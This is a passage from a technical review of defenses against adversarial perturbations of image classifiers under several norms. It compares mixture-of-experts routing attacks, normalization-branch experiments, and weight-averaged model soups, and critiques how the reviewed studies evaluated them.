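If the figure is the complete model's accuracy, it is also an upper limit on union accuracy, since the attack uses an l-infinity perturbation. The limits at the default tolerance compare with the reported union accuracies as follows (in percent):

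| Dataset | Reported union, Robust CurveMoE | Limit from the targeted attack | Union, ERMC | Union, MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 18.23 | 14.58 | 15.86 | 15.21 |
| ImageNet-100 | 39.65 | 38.18 | 37.52 | 35.84 |

On CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE would lose its reported advantage and fall below both baselines. On ImageNet-100, it would lead MSD by at most 2.34 points and ERMC by at most 0.66, which is less than the variation between ERMC's runs. This comparison assumes that the attacker used the same l-infinity radii as in the main experiments. The baselines have no router, so they don't have this hidden weakness, although a better attack might lower their figures too.

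If the figure is instead the l1 expert's own accuracy, it does not limit the complete model's accuracy, because an image that the l1 expert mislabels may still reach another expert that labels it correctly. Calculating the damage would require knowing how often the attack changed the routing, which Zhang and Wang do not report. The name "l1 expert" is also imprecise, because three layers have separate routers and an image may pass through the l1 version in only some of them.

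On either reading, the result for ImageNet-100 at the widest tolerance is lower than expected from the selection rule. ERMC's single network has its lowest accuracy, 40.46%, under l-infinity attacks. If the best network on Robust CurveMoE's curve scored about the same, every network within 10 points of it would score at least about 30%, but the targeted figure is 15.67%. Zhang and Wang apply the rule to complete networks, then take layers from them, insert those layers into a shared backbone and train them further. The finished experts can therefore be weaker than the networks that passed the rule.

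Even under the first reading, the targeted attack covers a small part of what an attacker could try. Four experts and three perturbation types make 12 combinations, and Zhang and Wang report only one. They do not report its counterpart, an l1 attack that sends images to the l-infinity expert. They also report results for only one value of λ and no attack on mixed routes, such as one that uses the l1 expert in the first routed layer and the clean expert in the next. Counting an image as misclassified if any of these attacks succeeds could only lower the accuracies further.

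## Whether the router or the expert is the weaker part

Few researchers have attacked the router and specialists of a type-based defense together, but several have attacked the routers of other mixtures of experts. The mixtures in this section all defend against a single norm, nearly always l-infinity, so their experts are not specialized by perturbation type. The results are evidence about how routing fails in general, but they seem to conflict. Attacks on some mixtures change the routing heavily but do little harm, while in other mixtures the router is the easiest part to exploit.

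### Early measurements

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) compared a vision transformer with a mixture of experts built on the same design. The mixture has 32 experts in every second feedforward layer, and a router picks two of them for each token, which represents a small patch of the image. Under 40-step l-infinity PGD attacks on ImageNet, the mixture made fewer errors than the transformer over a wide range of radii, though it used about 40% more computation per image.

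Puigcerver and colleagues also measured how much the attacks changed the routing. For each token, they divided the number of experts chosen both before and after the attack by the number chosen at either time, then subtracted the average from 1. In the first mixture layer, this rate reached about 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under AutoPGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size. Replacing one of a token's two experts gives a rate of 2/3, so an average of 0.5 could mean that three quarters of the tokens had one expert replaced. The mixture was still more robust than the transformer. They concluded that experts are largely redundant for inputs near a routing boundary.

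Their theory explains why redundancy matters. Take a soft mixture of two experts with outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$ and router weights π and 1 − π. The rate at which its output can change with the input is at most

$$\pi L_1+(1-\pi)L_2+\pi(1-\pi)\,|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,\|s_1-s_2\|$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ limit how quickly each expert's output can change, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the vectors from which the router computes its scores. The last term is the router's contribution. It disappears when the router is certain or when the experts agree. If π is 0.5 and the two vectors are 4 apart, the term is 0.8 for expert outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.1 for outputs of 0.55 and 0.45.

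A further theorem gives conditions under which linear experts are less sensitive than a single dense model, which uses all its parameters on every input. The best case is data that fall into orthogonal subspaces, with one expert for each. The dense model's weight vector is then the sum of the experts' vectors. With four experts whose vectors have length 1, the dense vector has length 2, so the dense model is twice as sensitive. If two experts instead receive opposite inputs with the same targets, the dense model's weights cancel to zero and the experts are more sensitive. The theorem assumes fixed routing, so it does not cover an attacker who changes the routing.

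A year later, *Robust Mixture of Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* measured the two parts separately. In its mixture, each router chooses between two experts, each a subset of a layer's channels. The first experiment adversarially trained only the routers of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and kept the other weights from ordinary training. Accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack rose from 0% to 37.6%. A dense network the size of a single route reached 47.7% with full adversarial training.

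The reported figures imply the following split of the test images (in percent):

| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Routing unchanged in every layer | 31.7 | 44.5 |
| Routing changed | 5.9 | 17.8 |

Most of the errors occurred on images whose routing had not changed, which is unsurprising since the experts had no adversarial training. Accuracy was 25% on images whose routing changed and 42% on the others, though the images whose routing changed may have been harder to classify.

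Adversarially training the remaining weights raised overall accuracy but made the routers less robust, because the experts they had adapted to then changed. The proposed method, AdvMoE, therefore alternates between updating the routers with the experts fixed and updating the experts with the routers fixed. This raised the mixture's accuracy from 45.6% to 51.8% under PGD and from 40.4% to 45.1% under AutoAttack, but took about twice as much computation to train. The full-size dense network reached 50.1% and 44.7%, so AdvMoE led it by 1.7 points under PGD and by 0.4 under AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

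### Evidence that the experts are weaker

In 2025, *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* concluded that experts are much more vulnerable than the router. The CIFAR-10 mixture has four ResNet-18 experts and a router that consists of one fully connected layer and picks a single expert. An attack on the experts builds its perturbation with the router's weights held at their values for the clean image. An attack on the router does the reverse and holds the experts' outputs fixed. In both cases the complete mixture then classifies the perturbed image. The table gives accuracy under 50-step l-infinity PGD attacks of radius 8/255 (in percent):

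| Training | Clean | Attack on whole mixture | Attack on experts | Attack on router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 52.5 | 3.1 | 54.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.1 | 53.7 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| RT-ER | 77.8 | 69.1 | 75.7 | 72.3 |

The conclusion rests on the first row, which also shows a problem with the attacks. An attacker who can target the whole mixture could reuse the perturbation that targets the experts, so the true accuracy under a whole-mixture attack cannot exceed 3.1%. The search for whole-mixture attacks missed those perturbations. Replacing the hard choice of expert with a weighted average while building the attack lowered the measured accuracy only to 46.0%.

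After adversarial training, the router attack lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, less than the expert attack does. But accuracy fell sharply partway through this training, on both clean and attacked images, which the paper attributes to the router switching to an expert that was still weak. The proposed remedy, RT-ER, adds a loss term that keeps the output of the router's second-choice expert stable under attack. After training with RT-ER, the router attack does more harm than the expert attack.

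Results on Tiny-ImageNet cast more doubt on the router attack. The adversarially trained mixture classifies 70.8% of clean images correctly and 83.8% of images under the router attack, so its accuracy is higher under attack than without it. These figures therefore do not measure how much harm a stronger attack on the router would do.

The theory in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* also emphasizes the experts. For a mixture with soft weights, its bound guarantees the correct label y for perturbations up to

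$$\epsilon=\min_{k\neq y}\frac{F_y(x)-F_k(x)}{\sum_i\big(2r_i+a_i(x)\,(L_i^{y}+L_i^{k})\big)}$$

where $F_k$ is the mixture's score for class k, $a_i$ is the router's weight on expert i, $r_i$ limits how quickly that weight can change, and $L_i^k$ does the same for the expert's score for class k. One sensitive expert with a large weight can make the guarantee very small. Unlike the bound from Puigcerver and colleagues, this one charges the same price for a change in routing whether or not the experts agree, so it cannot distinguish harmless misrouting from harmful misrouting.

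### Experts that do better without the router

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the router is switched off. They replaced residual blocks (groups of convolutional layers) near the end of a ResNet with mixtures of such blocks and trained the network on CIFAR-100 against l-infinity PGD attacks. The switch loss, a common load-balancing term, failed to keep all the experts in use, and the router sent most images to very few of them. An entropy-based alternative kept the routing more even and usually gave a more robust mixture.

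They then sent every image through one fixed expert. With the switch loss, some single experts beat the complete mixture under PGD in three of the five mixtures tested. These experts reached about 25% accuracy in the mixtures with 4 and 16 experts and about 22% in the mixture with 32, up to 7.5 points above an ordinary ResNet-18.

Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that these experts became robust because they received most of the adversarial training, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If the router had sent every attacked image to one expert, always using that expert would not have changed the accuracy. The router must have sent some attacked images to other experts, or seldom chosen the most robust one. Either way, routing lowered the mixture's accuracy. The size of the loss is less certain, because the best of 32 experts will score well partly by chance, and a fair test has to build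 a new attack for each expert tested alone.

### Attacking both parts in video models

In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed stronger attacks on the router. Their mixture classifies human actions in UCF-101 videos, and its router picks one of four 3D ResNet-18 experts for each clip. Their basic attack adds a term that rewards a large change in output for a small change in input, and it adapts the step size to each frame. A guided version also pushes the router toward the expert it ranked last for the clean clip, on the assumption that this expert handles the clip badly.

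The next table shows the results for an adversarially trained mixture with about 50% accuracy on clean clips (accuracy in percent, l-infinity radius 8/255):

| Target | PGD | Basic attack | Guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 42.2 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| Experts | 32.0 | 28.1 | – |
| Whole mixture | 22.1 | 15.1 | – |
| Whole mixture and router jointly | – | 7.0 | 5.0 |

The experts look weaker than the router under PGD, as they did in the ordinary image mixture, but the router looks weaker under the stronger attacks. A router may therefore withstand PGD only because PGD failed to find the perturbations that would fool it.

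The joint attack adds the router's loss to the loss of the whole mixture. The basic attack on the whole mixture is the fairest comparison because it uses the same search, and it leaves 15.1% accuracy. Adding the router's loss cuts this to 7.0%, and guiding the router toward the last-ranked expert cuts it to 5.0%. In principle, an attack on the whole mixture already covers both the router and the experts, so the ten-point difference comes from perturbations that the basic attack failed to find.

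Wang and colleagues also trained a defense in three steps, first hardening the router, then the weak experts that the router attack exposes, and then the whole mixture. Accuracy under the guided joint attack rose to 34.0%, compared with 6.2% for ordinary adversarial training. The joint attack was barely stronger than an attack on the experts alone, which reduced accuracy to 34.3%. The guided router attack reduced accuracy only to 51.9%, from 54.3% on clean clips. The training used attacks closely related to the test attacks, but accuracy under AutoAttack also rose, from 21.4% to 34.3%.

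### When misrouting makes a mixture worse than a dense model

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) studies misrouting in a linear model. Each input has one block of features per expert, and only one block carries the signal that determines the target. Gaussian noise affects every block. When routing is correct, the expert uses only the block with the signal and avoids the noise in the others. The paper shows theoretically that its expected error is then never higher than the dense model's.

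In the paper's misrouting case, the perturbation adds a signal to another expert's block that is stronger than the true one, so the router picks the wrong expert. The theorem gives an error for each model but no general rule for which error is larger. The paper concludes that the dense model might do better in some cases, such as when only two experts are ever in use.

A small calculation in their setting shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two equally common experts with one feature each, the target equals the active feature, and each feature has variance 1 and noise variance 0.1. The best weight is 0.91 for each expert and 0.83 for both features of the dense model. The misleading signal is twice as strong as the true one. The mean squared errors are:

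| Model | Correct routing | Misleading signal |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.09 | 4.39 |
| Dense | 0.17 | 2.94 |

The misleading signal hurts both models, but the dense model still uses the true feature, which the wrong expert ignores. The mixture has the lower average error only when the misleading signal appears in fewer than about 5% of inputs, so fairly rare misrouting can cancel a small gain from specialization.

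The theorem does not involve an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation within a norm bound. Sun and colleagues also tested image classifiers with random noise, and a mixture had 59.7% accuracy under the heaviest noise, compared with 46.6% for a dense transformer. But the mixture received larger images (384 pixels wide instead of 224), and the random noise was not chosen to steer the router.

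### The case for soft routing

Soft routing might avoid the problem by never relying on one expert. In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) argue that it removes the brittle boundaries of hard routing, gives smoother gradients for training and keeps working when an attack fools some of the experts. They combine nine ResNet-18 experts, of which one is first trained on clean images, four on single-step attacks and four on PGD attacks. All nine then train together with the gate. The experts specialize by attack algorithm, but all the attacks are bounded in l-infinity.

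On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 91.2% accuracy on clean images and 64.2% under a 100-step PGD attack of radius 8/255 with three restarts. A single adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 58.1% under the same attack. But an undefended ResNet-18 still had 37.1% accuracy, whereas MoRE's clean expert, also a ResNet-18, had fallen to 0% under PGD at that radius. Another warning sign is that the adversarially trained network had 41.5% accuracy under a single-step attack of radius 0.03 but 58.7% under ten steps at a slightly larger radius, although more steps should lower accuracy.

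Meymani and Razavi-Far let the gradient pass through the gate. Their adaptive attack adds only averaging over randomness, but the mixture is not random at test time. They report no attack that steers the gate toward the clean expert. The bound from Puigcerver and colleagues also limits the argument for smoothness, because a soft mixture's output can still change quickly where the gate splits its weight between experts whose outputs differ.

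### Why the findings differ

The harm from misrouting depends on how many images the attacker can misroute and how much accuracy those images lose:

$$\text{accuracy lost}=m\times d$$

Here m is the share of misrouted images and d is the average drop in accuracy on them. In the experiments by Puigcerver and colleagues, m was apparently large and d small, because the experts were nearly interchangeable. For some of the mixtures that Pavlitska and colleagues tested, d would be negative for images moved to one of the robust experts.

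In the video mixture, the guided router attack lowered accuracy by about 32 points. If misrouting caused all of that loss, d must have been at least 32 points, even if the attack misrouted every clip. But the perturbation also reaches the chosen expert and may have caused some of the loss there. These experts did not specialize by perturbation type, but they differed enough for the attacker to lower accuracy by changing which one the router chose. Uneven training can therefore make misrouting harmful without any deliberate specialization.

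The rest of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacks. A weak attack on the router yields a small m, so the router looks safe regardless of d. Most of the studies report only final accuracy, which doesn't show whether the router resisted the attack or the wrong experts were still accurate.

### What this predicts for routing by perturbation type

Type-based defenses make d large by design. With the single-norm networks that Liu and colleagues trained, some wrong choices of network remove all the accuracy and others remove almost none. The redundancy that protected the 2022 mixture should therefore protect a type-based defense only when its router confuses similar types.

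A type-based router may also misroute a larger share of images, because it has to respond to the perturbation itself, which the attacker chooses within the norm limits. The routers in this section choose experts mainly by an image's content, which a small perturbation can only partly disguise.

Ordinary PGD or AutoAttack on the whole defense should therefore overestimate robustness, and the error should grow as the specialists differ more. The targeted attack on Robust CurveMoE fits this prediction, since it did more damage when the selection rule allowed more specialized experts. To test the prediction in other designs, researchers would need to report which specialist each attacked image reaches and how accurate each specialist is under every perturbation type.

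The video defense suggests that training the router against attacks aimed at it could reduce m without making the experts alike. For each attack type, a type-based version would have to train against attacks that steer images toward each wrong specialist. With three types and three specialists, that adds six kinds of misrouting attack to the three ordinary attacks that averaged training already runs on every image.

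## What robustness to different norms shares and what it does not

The harm from sending an image to the wrong specialist depends on how much the specialists have in common. If resisting l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks requires largely the same features, a few type-specific parameters should be enough and many routing mistakes should be mild. Otherwise, whole layers or networks may have to be separate.

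Comparing trained networks does not directly show what robustness to different norms shares, because two networks trained the same way also differ. Swapping two channels in one layer, along with the corresponding weights in the next, changes thousands of parameters but no output. Outputs may also differ because of the random starting point or the order of the training images. A difference between an l1-trained and an l-infinity-trained network is evidence about the norms only if it is larger than the difference between two networks trained on the same norm.

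### Branch statistics, layer by layer

Liu and colleagues support the multi-domain hypothesis with a plot of differing branch statistics for 16 randomly chosen channels in one early layer of a VGG-16. In the network's first layer, however, the four sets of statistics are nearly the same, as they are in a wide ResNet.

The match in the first layer is unsurprising because pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a variance of roughly 0.06, and an l-infinity change of 0.03 to every value adds only about 0.0009 if the change is unrelated to the image. Attacks can have larger effects deeper in the network, so matching statistics in the first layer do not rule out differences in later layers.

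But the branches' statistics can be compared directly only at the first layer, because at later layers they also reflect any differences between the branches' scales and shifts.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues makes the statistics look even less important. They put gated batch normalization (GBN) into a single layer of the VGG-16 and varied the layer. Robustness was highest with GBN in an early layer, where the statistics differed least, and fell as they moved it deeper.

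The gate's weights sum to 1, so if the branches had the same statistics, scale and shift, the gate would have no effect and the output would be that of ordinary batch normalization. Something other than the running statistics must therefore account for the benefit in the first layer. Separate scales and shifts are one candidate, and another is that training normalizes each perturbation type in its own batch. Liu and colleagues call the indistinguishable statistics surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

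### What the dual normalization experiments imply

In the mixed training of clean and l-infinity-attacked images that Zhang and colleagues studied, separating only the scale and shift gave nearly the full benefit of separate branches. They also recombined the parts of a trained two-branch network at test time. The statistics in each row of the table come from one kind of image, passed through the network with one set of scales and shifts (accuracy in percent, l-infinity radius 8/255):

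| Scale and shift in use | Images behind the statistics | Scale and shift behind the statistics | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Attacked | Adversarial | 51.3 | 46.2 |
| Adversarial | Clean | Adversarial | 51.8 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial | Clean | Clean | 17.1 | 9.2 |
| Clean | Clean | Clean | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Clean | Attacked | Clean | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Replacing the statistics of attacked images with those of clean images does no harm, as long as the scales and shifts stay the same. Using statistics gathered with the other set of scales and shifts cuts accuracy under PGD by two thirds. The statistics therefore have to match the network's parameters, but it hardly matters whether they come from clean or attacked images. With the clean scales and shifts, no choice of statistics gives any robustness.

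Two further experiments, at a radius of 16/255, used the same batch normalization for clean and attacked images. The first gave them separate final layers and reached 16.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.5% for two normalization branches and 0.5% with no separate layers. The second shared every parameter but added a loss term that penalized differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version. That network reached 23.6% under AutoAttack and 68.9% on clean images, better on both than the adversarial branch of the two-branch network, which reached 61.8% on clean images. Changing the training loss can therefore relieve the conflict without separating any parameters.

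*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* reduces the separate part further, to one classification token for clean images and another for attacked ones. Each token is a single learned vector that a vision transformer reads out at the end. Using two tokens matched the classification performance of using two sets of normalization layers. Mixing the tokens in different proportions traded clean accuracy for robustness. If one vector can switch the network between the two behaviors, the shared weights must already support both.

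These results weaken the multi-domain hypothesis without refuting it. Different running statistics are poor evidence that two kinds of image need separate treatment. At a size of 16/255, random noise and an attack shift the statistics about equally, yet an ordinary network keeps 86.6% accuracy under the noise and 0% under the attack. GBN's gates can recognize perturbation types, most successfully in the first layers, which shows that the images are distinguishable. But images can be distinguishable without needing separate treatment, as with cats photographed by day and by night.

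It remains plausible that each perturbation type makes its own demands on the network, which would extend Zhang and colleagues' two-task account. A direct test would be to repeat their comparison with three norms, separating only the statistics in one network and only the scales and shifts in another.

### Fourier maps

Liu and colleagues also compared the frequencies at which networks fail. They used Fourier basis patterns, which are regular stripes that become narrower and more numerous as the frequency rises. They added one pattern at a time to 1,000 test images and mapped the error rates of four ResNet-20 networks, one undefended and three each trained against a different norm.

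The maps show that the l2-trained network is more sensitive to high frequencies and less sensitive to some low ones, while the l-infinity-trained network handles middle frequencies better. Swapping channels could not produce this difference, because the maps compare what the networks do, not their parameters.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation types have different frequencies and may come from different domains. But the maps measure the networks' weaknesses, not the frequencies in the attacks. Measuring those frequencies would require a Fourier transform of the perturbations themselves. They also compare only one network per norm. Without a second l2-trained network, the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the norm rather than the training run.

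The l1 map also comes from a network whose accuracy is 70.3% under an l1 PGD attack but only 22.4% under the Brendel and Bethge attack, so it is not a good example of l1 robustness.

### Layers that matter for several norms

To decide which layers of Robust CurveMoE should have separate experts, Zhang and Wang computed the average squared gradient of the loss per parameter for each block of a ViT-Tiny, once for clean images and once for each norm. A large value means that small changes to the block strongly affect that loss.

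A few blocks were far more sensitive than the rest. Some were influential for every objective, while the influence of others differed noticeably between clean and attacked images. Zhang and Wang contrast classifying clean images with resisting attacks, as in the dual normalization experiments, but they do not describe any block as important for one norm and unimportant for the others.

However, shared sensitivity does not imply shared features. Suppose the l1 loss has a gradient of (1, 0) in some block and the l-infinity loss has a gradient of (−1, 0). Both squared gradients equal 1, so the block looks equally important for the two norms. Yet any step that lowers one loss raises the other. Squaring discards the angle between the gradients, which would reveal this conflict.

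The selection rule averages each block's sensitivity over the three norms, so it also favors blocks that matter for robustness to several of them. For example, a block with sensitivities of 3, 3 and 3 ranks above one with 7, 1 and 0. Robust CurveMoE therefore places its experts in these shared blocks. This makes sense if robustness to one norm conflicts with robustness to another there, but the sensitivities alone do not show such a conflict.

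### Why l1 and l-infinity robustness can cover l2

A better test is whether a model can become robust to one norm without training on it. The l2 norm is the natural choice because its perturbations lie between those of the other two.

For an affine classifier, which labels an input by the sign of w·x + b, robustness to the two extreme norms implies robustness to l2. Let m be the absolute value of w·x + b for a correctly labeled input. The smallest changes that flip the label have sizes

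$$r_1=\frac{m}{\|w\|_\infty},\qquad r_2=\frac{m}{\|w\|_2},\qquad r_\infty=\frac{m}{\|w\|_1}$$

in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so $\|w\|_2^2\le\|w\|_\infty\|w\|_1$, and therefore

$$r_2\;\ge\;\sqrt{r_1\,r_\infty}$$

With the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 12 and 8/255, this gives an l2 radius of about 0.61, more than the usual 0.5.

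Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, derived the exact value geometrically. An affine classifier gives the same label to every input in a half-space. If the half-space contains both the l1 ball and the l-infinity ball, it also contains their convex hull, which is every point on a line segment between two points of the balls. The hull contains a much larger l2 ball than the union of the two balls does. For a classifier that isn't affine, the only l2 changes sure to be safe are those small enough to lie inside one of the two balls, up to a size of about 0.22.

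Networks with ReLU activations are affine only within small regions, so the larger radius is a guarantee only where those regions are big enough. Croce and Hein later tested how well it works as a rule of thumb. Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), attacks each batch with either l1 or l-infinity and never with l2. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways (accuracy in percent):

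| Training | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 only | 59.5 | 64.9 | 22.1 |
| l2 only | 25.3 | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| l-infinity only | 6.3 | 59.7 | 48.1 |
| l1 and l-infinity (E-AT) | 53.0 | 66.4 | 43.0 |
| All three (MSD) | 49.5 | 65.9 | 44.9 |

Without any l2 attacks in training, E-AT comes within 2.3 points of the l2-trained network and slightly exceeds MSD, which did train on l2. This supports the rule only weakly, because training on l1 alone already gives 64.9%.

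In a second, more telling experiment, Croce and Hein varied the two training radii while keeping their product constant, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The convex hull argument implies the same l2 robustness for every pair, whereas the argument from the two balls alone implies safe l2 radii ranging from 0.13 to 0.44. The measured l2 robustness was similar for every pair, consistent with the hull argument. A single network therefore seems to need few features to resist l2 attacks beyond those that resist l1 and l-infinity attacks.

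### l2 robustness along the curve

Robust CurveMoE appears to offer further evidence of this kind. On its CIFAR-100 curve between an l1-trained and an l-infinity-trained network, l2 robustness has two peaks, both away from the ends.

The peaks may occur simply because the networks between the endpoints were trained to resist l2 attacks, rather than because they combine features from both endpoints. Zhang and Wang trained the curve with MSD, which includes l2 attacks, whereas neither endpoint had been trained on them. Training the curve on only l1 and l-infinity attacks would separate these explanations.

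Zhang and Wang report mean accuracies for the curve with a spread of 7.4 points for l1, 3.7 for l-infinity and 2.1 for l2. If the spread is over positions on the curve, as its size suggests, l2 robustness depends least on where a network lies between the two extremes. An l2 expert taken from the curve would then have little advantage over its neighbors.

### GBN without l2 training

GBN seems to contradict the results for l2. Liu and colleagues trained versions of it with one perturbation type left out, along with that type's branch. The table compares them with networks that have ordinary batch normalization (accuracy in percent under PGD, CIFAR-10, ResNet-20):

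| Network | l1 | l2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 31.7 | 32.1 |
| l1 only | 70.3 | 19.8 |
| l2 only | 39.8 | 62.8 |
| l-infinity only | 18.7 | 60.4 |
| GBN without l2 | 57.4 | 41.8 |
| GBN without l1 | 40.9 | 65.4 |
| GBN with all three | 58.5 | 69.5 |

Leaving l2 out of GBN's training lowers its l2 accuracy from 69.5% to 41.8%, less than 10 points above an undefended network. A network trained only on l-infinity reaches 60.4% under the same attack, so the drop may not mean that l2 robustness needs its own features. GBN without l2 adds l1 training, two more branches and a set of gates, yet its l2 accuracy is almost 19 points lower than that network's. Gradient masking may account for some of the 69.5%, but it would not explain this gap.

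Poor routing could explain the loss. The gates route images to clean, l1 and l-infinity branches. None of these is meant for l2-attacked images, and some handle them much worse than others. An l2 change of size 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.009, less than a third of the l-infinity limit, so a gate could easily misclassify the image as clean. If the l-infinity branch classified 60% of l2-attacked images correctly and the clean branch none, sending 30% of the images to the clean branch and the rest to the l-infinity branch would lower accuracy from 60% to 42%.

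Gates that select different branches in different layers could add to the damage. Each branch's statistics come from features that passed through the same branch in every earlier layer. If one gate selects l1 and the next selects l-infinity, the l-infinity branch receives features that its statistics do not fit. Mismatched statistics cut accuracy from 51.3% to 17.1% in Zhang and colleagues' work, though there the mismatch affected every layer. Blending branches is a less likely cause, since hard routing gave almost the same l2 accuracy, 40.2%.

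The affine result suggests another explanation, in which no branch would have been right. It requires one classifier that resists both l1 and l-infinity changes, but GBN trains each path through its branches against only one of them. For an affine classifier with 3,072 inputs, the guaranteed l2 radii are:

- about 0.03 if it resists only l-infinity changes of 8/255
- about 0.22 if it resists only l1 changes of 12
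- about 0.61 if it resists both.

Two specialists and a perfect router would therefore lack the protection that a single shared classifier gains as a side effect of training on both norms. GBN may keep some of this protection because its shared filters do train on both.

Liu and colleagues do not report which branches the gates chose for the l2 images. Bypassing the gates and running an l2 attack on each branch directly would separate the two explanations. The cause would be the gates if the l-infinity branch alone scored near 60%, and the separate training if every branch scored near 42%.

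The version without l1, by contrast, reaches 40.9% under l1 attacks, slightly more than the ordinary l2-trained network, so there is no sign that the gates reduce robustness to these attacks. It is still far below the full GBN's 58.5%, as expected for an extreme norm. Robustness to l2 and l-infinity places no comparable limit on the few large changes an l1 attacker can make.

### Switching norms and averaging weights

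Robustness to l1 attacks and robustness to l-infinity attacks seem to rely on related features, because a network trained for one can be adapted to the other much faster than training from scratch. Croce and Hein took a large l-infinity-trained network with 8.1% accuracy under l1 attacks and fine-tuned it on l1 attacks for three passes through the data. Its accuracy under l1 attacks rose to 70.2%, almost 10 points above the best earlier result, though the earlier result came from a smaller network with less training data. Short fine-tuning works poorly on networks that have had only ordinary training, so the quick gain depends on robust features the network had already learned, not only on general image features.

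The switch lowered accuracy under l-infinity attacks from 65.6% to 33.9%. The two kinds of robustness appear to share most of what takes long to learn but to conflict in how the network finally uses it. Low-rank experts are consistent with this, as is RoME's finding that full-layer experts tend to relearn the features common to all types.

Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested how compatible such networks are by averaging their weights. They trained a wide ResNet against one norm, fine-tuned copies of it against the other two for ten passes, and combined the parameters:

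$$\theta=w_\infty\,\theta_\infty+w_2\,\theta_{\infty\to2}+w_1\,\theta_{\infty\to1},\qquad w_\infty+w_2+w_1=1$$

Here $\theta_{\infty\to1}$ is the l-infinity-trained network after fine-tuning on l1. The result, called a model soup, is a single network of the original size and needs no further training. Changing the mixing weights moved robustness smoothly from one norm to another.

Two of their CIFAR-10 results concern l2. An intermediate mixture had the highest l2 robustness, above that of the network fine-tuned on l2. The soup with the highest union accuracy gave the l2 network no weight. Unlike the curve in Robust CurveMoE, these mixtures had no extra multi-norm training that could explain their l2 robustness. But averaging weights often improves networks in general, so it may partly explain the first result. Testing a soup of several networks all fine-tuned on l2 would show how much averaging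 contributes.

The best soup had a union accuracy of 42.0%, while fine-tuning on all three norms with MAX gave 47.2%. For l1 and l-infinity alone, joint training also gave better combinations of robustness to the two norms than any soup did. Averaging the networks' weights keeps what they share but handles the trade-off between norms less well than joint training does.

Averaging also depends on the fact that Croce and colleagues derived all the networks in a soup from one robust network, so their channels still correspond. Networks trained separately lack this correspondence, which is one reason Robust CurveMoE has to learn a curved path between its endpoints. Two networks trained separately on the same norm might also need a curve, so the need for one is not evidence that l1 and l-infinity robustness use different features. Similarly, the success of averaging networks with a shared origin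 does not prove that networks trained from scratch on different norms would learn the same features.

On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues mixed an ordinary network with the three robust ones and searched for the best soup for each of 15 image corruptions at five strengths. As pixelation became stronger, the best soups relied more on the l1 network, while for JPEG compression they relied on the l-infinity network. Random initialization cannot explain this difference, since the l1 network began as a copy of the l-infinity one. Among the comparisons between norms, this is the best evidence that training on l1 and on l-infinity teaches a network to handle different kinds of change, though ruling out chance would require repeated fine-tuning runs.
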